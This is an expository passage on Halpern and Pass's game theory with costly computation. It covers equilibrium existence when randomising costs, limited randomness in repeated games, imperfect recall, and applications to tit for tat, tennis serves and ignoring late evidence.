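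Halpern and Pass argue that the criticism need not apply when computation is costly. They change the primality example so that machines are free if they take at most T steps and cost 2 if they take longer. In practice, randomised tests for primes are much faster than deterministic tests that are always right. For some values of T, a randomised test that is almost always right might finish within T steps, while every deterministic test takes longer. The randomised test would then be better than any deterministic machine.

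This argument needs a further assumption. A randomised test that takes at most T steps uses at most T coin tosses. We can replace it with a deterministic machine that has a list of T toss results built into its program and runs just as fast. There is one such machine for each possible list, and their average payoff equals that of the randomised test, so at least one of them does at least as well. The randomised test can therefore be strictly best only if these machines are not available, or if the agent is also charged for their longer programs. The same reasoning applies in games with several players, as long as the other players' machines stay the same.

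Matching pennies is a simpler example. Suppose tossing the coin takes no effort, but placing it with a chosen face up takes effort worth one cent. If your opponent tosses, you win half the time whatever you do, so choosing a face just costs you a cent. Each player therefore strictly prefers to toss when the other does. This result depends on randomising taking less effort than choosing, and in many other situations the reverse is probably true.

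### Switching costs and faster computers

The usual argument for epsilon-equilibrium is that nobody will bother to change strategy for a very small gain. Halpern and Pass model this reluctance as a cost. They start with an epsilon-equilibrium and charge each player slightly more than epsilon for using any machine other than their current one. No change is then worth making, so the machines form an exact Nash equilibrium.

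If switching to another machine costs 2.10 in Halpern and Pass's one-round prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gains 2 but loses 2.10, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Such a large cost is hard to believe when switching just means saying a different word. Halpern and Pass find switching costs most convincing when one program is freely available, for example on a web page, and players would have to write any other program themselves. They also acknowledge that a high enough switching cost can turn any strategies that machines can carry out into an equilibrium.

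Since payoffs depend on complexity, a new computer can also change which machines are in equilibrium. Suppose a perfect primality test takes 150 steps at one cent each, and passing takes no time. Testing earns $2 − $1.50 = $0.50, less than the $1 for passing, so the player passes. On a computer twice as fast, the test takes 75 steps and earns $1.25, so the player should run it.

In their 2008 version, Halpern and Pass call an epsilon-equilibrium *robust* if it remains one after any upgrade that speeds up programs by at most a given factor, even if some programs speed up more than others. In the example, passing is robust to a doubling of speed only if epsilon is at least 25 cents. When computation is free, every Nash equilibrium is robust.

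### A player who is unsure what a program will do

Players in these games know the complexity of every machine on every input, although few people know this about the programs they use. The one-person version, which Halpern and Pass call a *computational decision problem*, allows for uncertainty about how long a machine will run, what it will output and whether the output is right.

The model does this by adding a state of the world, s, to the player's type, t. The player has a probability Pr(s, t) for each combination of the two. The complexity function C(M, s, t) gives the complexity of machine M in that state, and an *output function* O(M, s, t) gives the output that the player thinks M would produce. The expected utility of choosing M is

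Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where the sum runs over all states and types.

In the example with the deadline of 2^20 steps, a right answer earns 10, passing earns 1, and a late result loses 10. Suppose a wrong answer earns 0, and the player thinks a program has a two-thirds chance of finishing on time and, independently, a 90% chance of being right. This gives four kinds of state. The table compares running the program to the end with stopping it just before the deadline and passing.

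| State | Probability | Run to the end | Stop and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and on time | 0.60 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong but on time | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Right but late | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong and late | 0.03 | −10 | 1 |
| Average | | 5.67 | 6.33 |

Stopping in time is worth 0.67 more on average. If the program made its mistakes only on runs that were going to be late, every answer that arrived on time would be right. The average for stopping and passing would then rise to 7, while the average for running to the end would stay at 5.67. The model therefore needs probabilities for whole states, because separate probabilities for finishing on time and for being right would not be enough to compare the two policies.

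### States in which a composite number is prime

A player who chooses a machine before seeing a random number is uncertain in the ordinary way, because the number could be 15, which is composite, or 17, which is prime. But suppose the player has already seen the number, which is 8,051. This equals 83 × 97, so in the standard theory the player must be certain that it is composite. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the best machine would then print "not prime" and halt, and the player would never have a reason to run a test.

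The model therefore includes states in which 8,051 is prime, and the player can give them a probability of, say, 30%. Uncertainty about running time requires the same approach, because the number of steps a machine takes on a given input is also a mathematical fact. A player who is unsure whether a program will meet the deadline must give some probability to a state in which the program takes a different number of steps than it actually does. Philosophers call such states "impossible" possible worlds.

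Expected utility can be calculated over these states even though they sound paradoxical. For each state and number, a function called Prime equals 1 if the number counts as prime in that state and 0 if it does not. The player gets the prize when the machine's answer matches this value. The calculation does not depend on what 83 × 97 equals in a state where 8,051 is prime.

The drawback is that the model places no limits on players' beliefs. A player could be certain that 83 × 97 is 8,051 and still think that 8,051 is probably prime. Another could be sure that a useless program always gives the right answer, and would then be rational to choose it. The model determines which machine is best given a player's beliefs about mathematics, but not whether those beliefs are reasonable.

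### What players do not pay for

Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their theory makes several simplifications. The complexity of every machine on every input is *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Nobody has to run a machine to find out how long it takes. The theory also ignores the computation players need to work out which machine is best for them, and it lets them choose from the whole set of machines without having to invent any.

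Halpern and Pass consider these assumptions appropriate for players who have learned from experience or theoretical analysis how all the machines behave on the relevant inputs. This might describe a company that has used the same few scheduling programs every day for years, but it poorly describes someone who has to find or write a program for a new problem.

In the one-person model, players no longer need to know the costs, but they still need a probability for each possible running time, and the model doesn't charge them for working these out. It also still doesn't charge them for finding the best machine, which can be a large advantage. In the factoring game, for example, the second player should give up only if no machine can find the factors often enough to justify its cost. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked for decades on how hard factoring is, yet the theory assumes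 that the player knows the answer before the game begins.

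## Whether an equilibrium exists when computation is charged for

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players can use mixed strategies. The theorem assumes that mixing is free. Halpern and Pass use rock-paper-scissors to show that there may be no equilibrium when players are charged for mixing.

### Paying to randomise

In Halpern and Pass's game, a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a draw scores 0. Using a program that always makes the same choice lowers a player's score by 1, and using one that randomises lowers it by 2.

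Before the charge for computation, a program that randomises has an expected payoff equal to a weighted average of what rock, paper and scissors would each earn against the opponent. The best of the three earns at least as much, and a player who always makes that choice is charged 1 less, so neither program can randomise in equilibrium. Two programs that each make a definite choice are not in equilibrium either. If the choices are the same, each player can gain 1 by switching to the one that beats it, and if they differ, the loser can gain 2 by switching.

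Halpern and Pass have the player switch to the move that beats the opponent's most likely move, which is not always the best reply. Against an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time, scissors 35% and paper 25%, paper earns 0.05 on average, but rock earns 0.10. This matters in their later version of the example, where the surcharge for randomising can be as small as we like. A player who tosses a coin to choose between rock and paper earns 0.075 before costs, so switching to paper would lower the player's net payoff if the surcharge were below 0.025. Switching to rock would still raise it, so their conclusion that no equilibrium exists holds.

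The same argument applies to any game in which all definite actions cost the same and randomising costs more. Such a game has an equilibrium only if the game without these costs has one in definite actions. The prisoner's dilemma still has its equilibrium, but matching pennies has none, because its only equilibrium requires randomising.

Nash's proof fails here because it relies on the fact that, in ordinary games, if rock and paper are both best replies, so is any mixture of the two. Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2015), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, point out that this need not hold when mixing uses up resources. A program that plays rock 999 times in 1,000 still has the whole surcharge for randomizing deducted from its payoff.

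### Ten thousand free steps

An equilibrium can also fail to exist when there is no surcharge for randomising. In another version of the game, Halpern and Pass make the first 10,000 steps of computation free and charge for any after that. The programs can toss fair coins. One way to choose evenly among rock, paper and scissors is to toss two coins, play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, and toss both again after two tails. This takes fewer than three tosses on average, but no fixed number of tosses guarantees that it finishes.

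No other method avoids the problem. A program that always stops within T steps tosses at most T coins, which can fall in 2^T equally likely ways. If m of these lead to rock, the probability of rock is m/2^T. For this to equal 1/3, 2^T would have to equal 3m, but no power of 2 is divisible by 3.

The game has no equilibrium. Against any opponent, the average payoffs of rock, paper and scissors add up to zero, so at least one of them earns zero or more, and playing it is free. Each player must therefore get at least zero in equilibrium. Since one player's winnings are the other's losses, this is possible only if both get exactly zero and neither pays for computation. Both programs then always stop within the free steps, so neither plays all three actions equally often. But against an opponent who plays some actions more often than others, at least one action earns more than zero on average,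 so a player could gain by switching to it.

A three-sided die would solve the problem for rock-paper-scissors. But no fixed number of throws of such a die gives a probability of exactly 1/2, so matching pennies would have no equilibrium with this die.

Some games require probabilities with much larger denominators than a third. Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria*, measure the complexity of a mixed strategy by the smallest common denominator of its probabilities. In one of their games, each player has eight actions and every payoff is 0 or 1. In the only equilibrium, the second player uses each action with probability 1/8, which takes three coin tosses. The first player's probabilities are 6/34, 2/34, 3/34, 1/34, 4/34, 5/34, 4/34 and 9/34. If the first player could only use denominators up to 33, the game would have no equilibrium.

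Orzech and Rinard construct similar games with any number of actions, n. The second player's probabilities have denominator n, while the denominator of the first player's grows exponentially with n. The usual sampling methods require a player to store these probabilities, which takes memory proportional to n² for the first player and n for the second. This memory requirement is separate from the need for random bits. Simulating a very slightly biased coin takes about as many random bits as simulating a fair one, but storing the bias exactly can take any amount of memory.

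### When an equilibrium does exist

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if computation is free and the game is finite and computable. The game is finite if there are finitely many types and a limit on the length of each machine's output, so that there are finitely many actions. It is computable if the payoffs and the probabilities of the types are *computable* numbers, meaning that a machine can approximate them as closely as we like.

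This goes beyond Nash's theorem, which guarantees only that some real numbers can serve as the equilibrium probabilities. Nash showed that in some games with rational payoffs, every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities. Some irrational numbers, such as √2, are computable, but most real numbers are not, and a Turing machine could not play an equilibrium that required an uncomputable probability.

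To deal with this, Halpern and Pass write the conditions for an equilibrium as a list of polynomial equations and inequalities. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, let r, p and s be the first player's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, and r′, p′ and s′ the second player's. The first player's average payoff is

V = r(s′ − p′) + p(r′ − s′) + s(p′ − r′).

The probabilities r, p and s must be at least 0 and add up to 1, and no definite choice may earn more than V:

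V ≥ s′ − p′, V ≥ r′ − s′, V ≥ p′ − r′.

The second player must meet the same kind of conditions. By Nash's theorem, a list like this always has a solution in the real numbers. It might not have one in a smaller number system, just as x² = 2 has no solution among the fractions. But the real numbers and the computable numbers are both *real closed fields*, which are ordered number systems where every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. Since the coefficients in the list are computable, the Tarski–Seidenberg transfer principle implies that the list has a computable solution too.

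A machine must then be able to act with these probabilities. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one section per action, with lengths equal to the probabilities, and uses coin tosses to write a random binary fraction one digit at a time. As soon as the digits show which section the fraction lies in, the machine takes the corresponding action. With three equal sections, the first toss never determines the section, the second does so half the time, and each later toss does so in half of the remaining cases. The machine needs three tosses on average, but the number has no upper limit, which is why the theorem does not cover the game with 10,000 free steps.

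Another theorem allows charges for everything except randomising. The players start with a finite set of deterministic machines. They may also use any machine that tosses coins to pick one of these, without looking at the type, and then runs it. Halpern and Pass call the enlarged set the *computable convex closure* of the original. Randomising is free if the complexity of a run is just the complexity of the machine the coins picked. An equilibrium then exists if the game is computable and has finitely many types.

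The proof treats each deterministic machine as a single action, whose payoff is the machine's earnings after all charges, averaged over the types. This gives an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. The argument about computable numbers and coin tosses shows that machines can play that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if the charge for a randomising program is 1, the same as for the others, the players can again use all three actions equally often, and each gets −1 on average.

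This theorem covers the model of Ben-Sasson and colleagues, where mixing adds no cost. It also applies to cases that their own results on constant-sum games do not cover. If chess players who rent computers by the hour choose from a finite list of deterministic programs and can mix them at no added cost, their game still has an equilibrium.

### How much the missing equilibrium matters

One reply is to settle for an epsilon-equilibrium. How well this works depends on the costs. In the game with 10,000 free steps, players can toss pairs of coins as before and play rock if they get 10,000 tails. An opponent who always plays paper then wins about 10^−3,010 per game on average. Even with only ten free tosses, the opponent would win less than 0.001 per game on average.

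Allowing approximate equilibria helps much less in the game with the surcharge. A player who randomises can always gain at least 1 by stopping, and if neither player randomises, at least one of them can gain 1 or more by switching. So no pair of programs is an epsilon-equilibrium for any epsilon below 1, the difference between a win and a draw. If the surcharge were only 0.01, playing all three actions with equal probability would be an epsilon-equilibrium with epsilon equal to 0.01.

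Halpern and Pass also show that arbitrarily close approximate equilibria exist when only a limited amount of randomising is free. They use a theorem of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, by which players who each have n actions need to mix over only about (log n)/ε² of them. But finding such an equilibrium may still take a lot of computation. Orzech and Rinard cite a result by the computer scientist Aviad Rubinstein (not the Rubinstein of the automata) that, for ε below some constant, finding an ε-equilibrium is as hard as a class of problems with no known fast solution.

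Halpern and Pass take another answer from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who interprets a mixed equilibrium as a description of beliefs. Each player makes a definite choice, and the probabilities express what the others expect. If you think your opponent is equally likely to choose rock, paper or scissors, any definite choice is a best reply, and making one avoids the charge for randomising. Halpern and Pass add that the beliefs must be computable. This interpretation is convincing for a single game against a stranger, especially if the stranger comes from a population in which a third of people always play rock, a third paper and a third scissors. It is less convincing for two people who meet repeatedly, because each will learn from the other's choices, and a player who needs to stay unpredictable will need some source of unpredictability.

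Halpern and Pass see the absence of an equilibrium as "a feature" of the theory. People find it hard to randomise, and the surcharge represents this difficulty. Rock-paper-scissors has championships and strategy books, and champions clearly do not play all three actions equally often and independently, since nobody could expect to beat other players that way. The absence of an equilibrium fits this evidence, but we cannot infer from it what champions do instead, because it would fit many different patterns of play equally well.

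A player can also ask the more modest question of how much they can guarantee themselves. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) studies this for players with a limited supply of randomness, measured by *entropy*, the average number of fair coin tosses that a random choice is worth. Suppose someone plays matching pennies for a stake of 1 per round and has half a toss of randomness per round. If they use the same amount in every round, they can do no better than choosing one face about 89% of the time, and an opponent who knows this wins 0.78 per round on average. If they instead toss a fair coin every second round and play heads in the others, the opponent can win at most 0.5 per round on average. In rock-paper-scissors with a surcharge for randomising, choosing each move with equal probability guarantees a better result than any definite choice as long as the surcharge is below 1, although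 it is not part of an equilibrium.

### Running out of random bits

A player who has enough randomness to play a game once may not have enough to play it a thousand times. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011), Budinich and Fortnow found that the repeated game has no equilibrium, even an approximate one, when the players have far fewer random bits than there are rounds.

Suppose a player has 20 random bits to use over 1,000 rounds. There are about a million possible strings of 20 bits, and each determines how the player responds to anything the opponent does. An opponent with unlimited computing power can list the strings that fit the moves so far and, in each round, bet on the move that most of them would produce. Every wrong guess eliminates at least half the list, so the opponent makes at most 20 mistakes and wins at least 980 rounds.

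*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the result to every two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires randomising. In these games, the number of random bits must grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In other games, a fixed number is enough, however long the game lasts, if each player has some single-round equilibrium that gives them more than the worst payoff the others can force on them. The prospect of losing this extra payoff can keep players to a plan of mostly non-random actions. According to Orzech and Rinard, Arthaud proved in 2023 that in any repeated game, either a constant amount of randomness is enough for some equilibrium, or every equilibrium requires at least one player to use an amount proportional to the number of rounds.

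These results assume that the opponent can do unlimited computation. If the opponent can't, a short random seed may be enough for an equilibrium to exist. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If such functions exist, as most cryptographers assume, a player can use one to stretch a few random bits into a long sequence that no efficient program can tell from a random one. The opponent in the example above could no longer work through the list of possible seeds. Hubáček and Naor's paper with Ullman also proves the converse for repeated zero-sum games, that without one-way functions an efficient opponent can exploit any player whose randomness grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

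### Arms races

Limits on computation can also remove an equilibrium. Halpern and colleagues study sequences of games that get larger, as when Bitcoin's puzzles get harder or the users of an encryption scheme choose longer keys. Each player chooses one machine for the whole sequence. There is no charge for computation, but the machine's running time on the nth game must be *polynomial*, meaning at most some fixed power of n. In an equilibrium here, a player may still gain by switching machines, but only by an amount that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. The definition allows these small gains because a player can almost always improve slightly by making a few more guesses.

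In game n, both players receive the same list of about log n puzzles, each asking them to reverse a one-way function. Solving more puzzles raises a player's payoff at the other's expense. When n is about a million, the answers are strings of 20, 40, 60 bits and so on, up to 400. Trying every possible answer takes about n steps for the first puzzle, n² for the second and n³ for the third. Any machine that meets the time limit has a running time bounded by some fixed power of n, so it fails on nearly all the later puzzles. Slower machines, bounded by a higher power, are also allowed and can solve more puzzles, so whichever machines the players choose, each would do better by switching to a slower one. Halpern and colleagues prove that, if sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, then for every epsilon there is a game of this kind with no epsilon-equilibrium.

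A fixed limit on the number of steps does not guarantee an equilibrium either. In another of Halpern and Pass's games, each player has T steps in which to play matching pennies and then print as many characters as possible. Whoever prints more gets a bonus of 1. Tossing a coin takes at least one step, so a player who randomises can print at least one character fewer than a player who doesn't. As in rock-paper-scissors with a surcharge for randomising, neither player will randomise, and no pair of definite choices is stable. The game has no epsilon-equilibrium for any epsilon below 1. It does not charge for computation, but the bonus makes every step valuable. The result holds even if the players choose from a finite set of machines.

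A 2019 version of the paper, *On the existence of Nash Equilibrium in games with resource-bounded players*, adds the positive result that every such sequence of games has an epsilon-equilibrium if players can use any Turing machine, however slow. This is plausible because each game in the sequence is finite, so a machine with unlimited time can search for an approximate equilibrium before it plays. In some games that never end, by contrast, there is a computable strategy with no computable best reply. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) identifies these games for players who care about their long-run average payoff.

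### Machines that forget

A machine in a sequential equilibrium must be the best choice at the start as well as later, so every sequential equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors with a surcharge has no Nash equilibrium, and therefore no sequential equilibrium.

Halpern and Pass prove that when players plan everything beforehand and there are finitely many machines, any game with a Nash equilibrium also has a sequential equilibrium with the same outcomes. The machines in a Nash equilibrium can make bad choices only at states they never reach, so replacing those choices with the best available ones does not change the outcomes. If players are charged for every state, as in Rubinstein's model, they will already have removed the unreached states, and there will be no bad choices to replace.

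If players can reconsider midway, even a one-player game may have no sequential equilibrium. In Halpern and Pass's example, the player receives a position in a fixed string of n bits and can either name the bit at that position, for a payoff of 10, or give up and get 0. The string has no description shorter than itself, so a machine that stores all of it needs about n states. The charge for complexity makes any machine with more than 0.9n states not worth using, and a wrong answer carries a large penalty, so the best plan at the start is to give up. But the first digit of the position shows which half of the string contains the bit. After reading it, the player would rather switch to a machine that stores only that half, which needs about 0.5n states and is therefore below the limit.

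Charging for memory also gives players a reason to forget things, which game theorists call *imperfect recall*. A game from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein shows why this is troublesome in the standard theory. A coin toss puts the player in situation A or B, and the player sees which. The player can stop and get 2, or continue. A player who continues forgets the situation and must then choose left or right:

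| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 3 | −6 |
| Situation B | −2 | 4 |

The best plan is to stop in A, and to continue and choose right in B, for an average of 3. But a player in A would prefer to continue and choose left, since that gives 3 and stopping gives only 2. This works only if they remember changing their plan. Otherwise they will choose right, as planned, and lose 6. The description of the game does not specify what they will remember.

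In a machine game, the machine's state determines what the player remembers. Halpern and Pass compare a small machine, which is free and follows the best plan, with a larger one that keeps A and B apart throughout and costs 0.75. The larger machine earns 2.25 in A and 3.25 in B. Its average of 2.75 is less than the small machine's, so the player should choose the small one beforehand. Once in A, though, the player would rather have the larger machine, which earns 2.25 there instead of 2. The only remaining question is whether the player can acquire more memory partway through.

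The results depend on how one turns a game into a machine game. Suppose Alice can either end a game at once, giving each player 1, or let Bob choose between 3 each and nothing for either. In the standard theory, Bob's threat to choose nothing is not credible, since he would not carry it out if given the choice. In Halpern and Pass's machine version, Bob can use a machine that prints his threatened choice without reading Alice's move. The machine never reaches a state in which Bob learns that Alice has let him choose, so he has no occasion to reconsider, and his threat can be part of a sequential equilibrium.

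The results also depend on when players reconsider. Halpern and Pass assume that a player who reconsiders at some state does so on first reaching it. They also discuss a player who checks the machine at a random moment, sees its state and decides whether to replace it. Piccione and Rubinstein's absentminded driver passes two identical exits on a motorway and cannot remember at either whether it is the first. In a machine version of this example, a player who checks at random may have no sequential equilibrium, even though complexity is local and a Nash equilibrium exists.

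## Cooperation, poor randomising and biased beliefs derived from computing costs

Halpern and Pass argue that simple assumptions about the cost of computing can explain behaviour that standard game theory treats as irrational. Their examples include cooperating in games with a known end, serving in a pattern in tennis, ignoring late evidence, and never reconsidering a health plan. Each explanation depends on the cost they choose.

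### Tit for tat with a charge for memory

The first example is the prisoner's dilemma, again with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, −3 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector against −5 for the other player. The players repeat the game for N rounds, and both know N. Neyman explained cooperation in such games by capping the number of states. Halpern and Pass instead charge an amount α to any machine that uses memory. They also discount future payoffs, so a payoff of r in round m is worth d^m × r, where d is between 0.5 and 1.

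In each round, a player's machine receives the opponent's last move as input. Tit for tat only copies this move, so it needs no memory and incurs no complexity charge.

Suppose the opponent uses tit for tat. A player who first defects in some round k before the last gains 2 in that round, by getting 5 instead of 3. But the opponent defects in the next round, and the player then gets at most −3 instead of 3. Over the whole game, the player's payoff changes by at most

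2d^k − 6d^(k+1),

which is negative for any d above 1/3. The only profitable plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, for a gain of 2d^N. A machine that does this has to keep track of the round number, which requires memory. Counting is therefore not worth its cost if

α ≥ 2d^N.

A machine without memory could still defect at random and hope to hit the last round. However, all it receives in round N is the news that the opponent has just cooperated, and it receives the same news in round 2. If there are more than two rounds, it is therefore at least as likely to defect too early as to defect for the first time in round N. Defecting too early loses at least 6d^N − 2d^(N−1). If the machine first defects in the last round with probability p, its expected gain is at most

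p × d^(N−1) × (2 − 4d),

which is negative when d is above 0.5. Neither kind of machine can do better than tit for tat, so two players who use it are in equilibrium.

With d = 0.9, the charge must be at least 0.70 for a game of 10 rounds, 0.24 for 20 rounds and 0.01 for 50 rounds. The required charge falls because discounting makes a payoff in round 50 worth about 0.5% of its face value. Such steep discounting is hard to justify for an experiment that lasts half an hour. Without discounting, the charge must be at least 2 however long the game is, two thirds of what a player earns from a round of cooperation.

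Halpern and Pass suggest that the cost of memory might instead grow with the number of rounds. For example, if each bit of memory costs 0.25, counting 200 rounds takes eight bits and costs 2, which cancels the gain from defecting at the end. Counting ten rounds takes four bits and costs only 1, so tit for tat would not be an equilibrium in the shorter game.

Halpern and Pass add that some cooperation can survive even if only one player is charged for memory. That player uses tit for tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. The charge must be higher in this case because the charged player, expecting the opponent to defect in round N, would gain 2d^(N−1) + 2d^N by defecting in the last two rounds. With d = 0.9 and ten rounds, the charge must be at least 1.47 to prevent this, about twice what is needed when both players are charged.

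Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, for any charge and any number of rounds. A machine that always defects needs no memory, and neither player can gain by switching, because cooperating with such a machine yields −5 instead of −3. The charge for memory therefore makes cooperation possible, but gives no reason to expect it over permanent defection. Halpern and Pass point out that tit for tat did very well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments between computer programs. That may explain why people would think of using it.

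A more serious difficulty is that the machine gets the opponent's last move for free. In Rubinstein's model, copying that move takes a second state, so two players who use tit for tat are not in equilibrium. Halpern and Pass say their result still holds with extra charges for randomness or computation, provided machines as simple as tit for tat remain free. People plausibly find it easier to remember one move than to count to 50, but the equilibrium also requires that copying the opponent cost no more than cooperating unconditionally. If it costs slightly more, mutual tit for tat is only an epsilon-equilibrium.

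### Patterns in tennis serves

In tennis, a server who always serves to the same side is easy to beat, so the server has to be unpredictable. Walker and Wooders illustrate this in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001) with a game in which the server chooses a side and the receiver guesses which. The table gives the server's chance of winning the point.

| | Receiver expects left | Receiver expects right |
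|---|---|---|
| Server serves left | 58% | 79% |
| Server serves right | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium, the server serves left 8/15 of the time and the receiver expects left two thirds of the time. The server then wins 65% of points whichever side the serve goes to. The theory therefore predicts that servers win equally often on both sides. It also predicts that each serve's direction is independent of earlier serves, because a receiver could exploit any pattern.

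Walker and Wooders tested both predictions on 3,026 first serves from ten matches between top male professionals, most of them finals of major tournaments. They divided the serves into 40 groups by match, server and the side of the court he served from. The results fit the first prediction. Servers won 64% of points when they served left and 65% when they served right, and the difference was significant at the 5% level in only one group, fewer than the two or so expected by chance.

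The second prediction failed. Walker and Wooders counted *runs*, which are unbroken series of serves to the same side. At the 1987 Australian Open, for example, Stefan Edberg's serves from one side of the court went left 47 times and right 22 times, in 40 runs. A random order would have averaged about 31. A few players switched sides too rarely. Pat Cash had only 28 runs in one group in 1988, where a random order would have averaged 38. Over all 40 groups, though, players switched too often, and a departure this large would have a probability of about 0.001 if serves were independent.

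Walker and Wooders applied the same tests to an earlier laboratory experiment, in which 50 students repeatedly played a simple card game for small sums, and found that the students did worse. Ten had significantly unequal win rates, and 15 failed the test of independence, 13 of them by switching too often.

In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) confirmed the excessive switching with nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 matches. They estimate that when a player who would otherwise serve right half the time has just served right, the chance of serving right again falls to 41.8% for men and 34.1% for women. Higher-ranked men are less predictable, but rank makes no significant difference among women.

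We can use Walker and Wooders's table to see what a receiver could gain from this pattern. Against a man who serves left 58.2% of the time after a serve to the right, a receiver who always expects left would hold the server to

0.582 × 58% + 0.418 × 73% = 64.3%

of those points, instead of 65%. That is about one extra point in 140. A receiver who lost even a little concentration by keeping track of the serves might well do better to ignore them.

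### Randomness that is good enough

Halpern and Pass argue roughly that a server could randomise well, perhaps using some feature of the surroundings, but would lose some concentration. A receiver who looked for patterns would also lose concentration, so the server only has to be random enough that looking for patterns isn't worthwhile.

As in repeated matching pennies, the formal version uses a *pseudorandom generator*, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. No machine with size and running time both at most T can predict the next bit of the string from the bits before it with probability above 1/2 + e. Such generators exist if, for example, it is hard to factor products of large primes.

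The game has n rounds. In each, the server picks a side and the receiver either guesses it or does nothing. If the guess is correct, the receiver gains 1 and the server loses 1. If it is wrong, the payoffs are reversed, and doing nothing gives both 0. The server can use enough random bits to seed a pseudorandom generator without charge, but faces a huge penalty for using more. The receiver incurs no charge for never guessing, a small charge for guessing with a machine within the limit T, and a huge penalty for using a larger or slower machine. In the proposed equilibrium, the server follows the generator's output and the receiver never guesses.

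A guess is right with probability at most 1/2 + e, so it gains the receiver at most

(1/2 + e) − (1/2 − e) = 2e

per round, or 2en over the game. The charge for guessing therefore has to be at least 2en to rule out every possible gain. Halpern and Pass set it at en + 1, which is enough only if en is at most 1. For cryptographic generators, e is so small that this makes no practical difference. It does matter for anything like a tennis match. With e = 0.08 and 75 serves, a receiver could gain up to 12 by guessing, but would pay a charge of only 7. Raising the charge to 2en repairs the argument.

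The server's side of the equilibrium is less secure, because it holds only if running the generator is free. The receiver never guesses, so the server gets 0 however it chooses its serves. If the generator cost even a little, the server would do better to serve left every time, and the receiver would then start guessing. Halpern and Pass avoid this by giving the server a free allowance of random bits, and they note that one can also limit the server's computation to T. These limits work like caps, unlike the small cost of randomising in the informal account, which would remove this equilibrium much as the surcharge does in rock-paper-scissors.

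The allowance of random bits can be very small if the server can compute for longer than the receiver. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* shows that, under standard assumptions, an approximate equilibrium is then possible with a number of random bits proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Real serves are also much easier to predict than the output of such a generator. A receiver can do better than chance by remembering only the last serve, while far more sophisticated methods fail to predict a pseudorandom sequence. The model shows why imperfect randomness can be good enough, but it does not explain why players switch too often rather than too rarely. Walker and Wooders point to psychological experiments in which people trying to produce random sequences also switch too often.

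The pattern may even have nothing to do with the difficulty of randomising. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* that muscle memory could make a serve that repeats the previous direction either more effective or easier to return. The best choice then depends on earlier serves, so successive serves can be correlated in equilibrium even if computation is free.

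Anderson and colleagues also include serves aimed at the receiver's body and let players take the score into account. With these changes, they find that most top players win more often with some serves than with others. They calculate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% if Djokovic had not adapted. They attribute such missed gains mainly to players' mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths. Halpern and Pass's model of serving cannot account for these mistakes, because its players already know the payoffs.

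### Why late evidence may be ignored

Psychologists have found that people often give too much weight to the first evidence they receive, and some stop taking in new evidence once they feel sure enough. Halpern and Pass derive this behaviour from a small cost of absorbing information, such as the effort of reading a newspaper article.

In their model, an agent guesses a hidden bit that is initially equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can read a series of signals, each of which independently matches the bit with probability ρ. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each signal costs c to read. Suppose ρ is 70%, c is 0.02, and the agent decides beforehand how many signals to read, then guesses the value that most of them show.

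| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.500 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.680 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.724 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.737 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 0.734 |
| 9 | 90.1% | 0.721 |

The table leaves out even numbers because a second signal, for example, can only agree with the first or produce a tie, so it never improves the guess. The best number to read is five, so the agent ignores all the rest, even if there are hundreds. With c = 0.05 the agent should read only one signal, and with c = 0.01 it should read eleven.

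The agent can do better by deciding when to stop based on the signals it has seen. With c = 0.02 and no limit on the number of signals, the best rule is to stop as soon as one answer is three signals ahead. The agent is then 92.7% sure of the answer and has read 6.4 signals on average, for a payoff of about 0.80. This is closer to the behaviour psychologists describe, since the agent stops once it reaches a certain level of confidence.

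In both versions, the agent gives equal weight to every signal it reads and none to the rest. The model explains why someone might stop reading, but not why someone who has read all the evidence would give the early part more weight. It also assumes that people read evidence in the order it arrives, even though the last five signals would be just as informative as the first five.

The same approach can produce *belief polarisation*, in which two people receive the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Halpern and Pass assume that the two start with slightly different beliefs and that each stops reading once confident enough. Suppose Ann has already seen one signal for 0 and Bob one for 1, and both stop when one answer is three signals ahead. The next six signals are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Ann stops after the first two, 92.7% sure that the answer is 0. Bob's signals now favour 0 by only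 one, so he reads on, and after all six he is 92.7% sure that the answer is 1. If Ann had read all six, she would have given 1 a probability of 70%.

If Ann and Bob each start one signal away from neutral, in opposite directions, as here, they end up on opposite sides about 15% of the time. But they disagree only because Ann stopped reading. If both had read everything, each signal would have moved them in the same direction, so their opinions could not have polarised. The model is therefore a better fit for people who choose how much news to follow than for people who have studied the same file from beginning to end.

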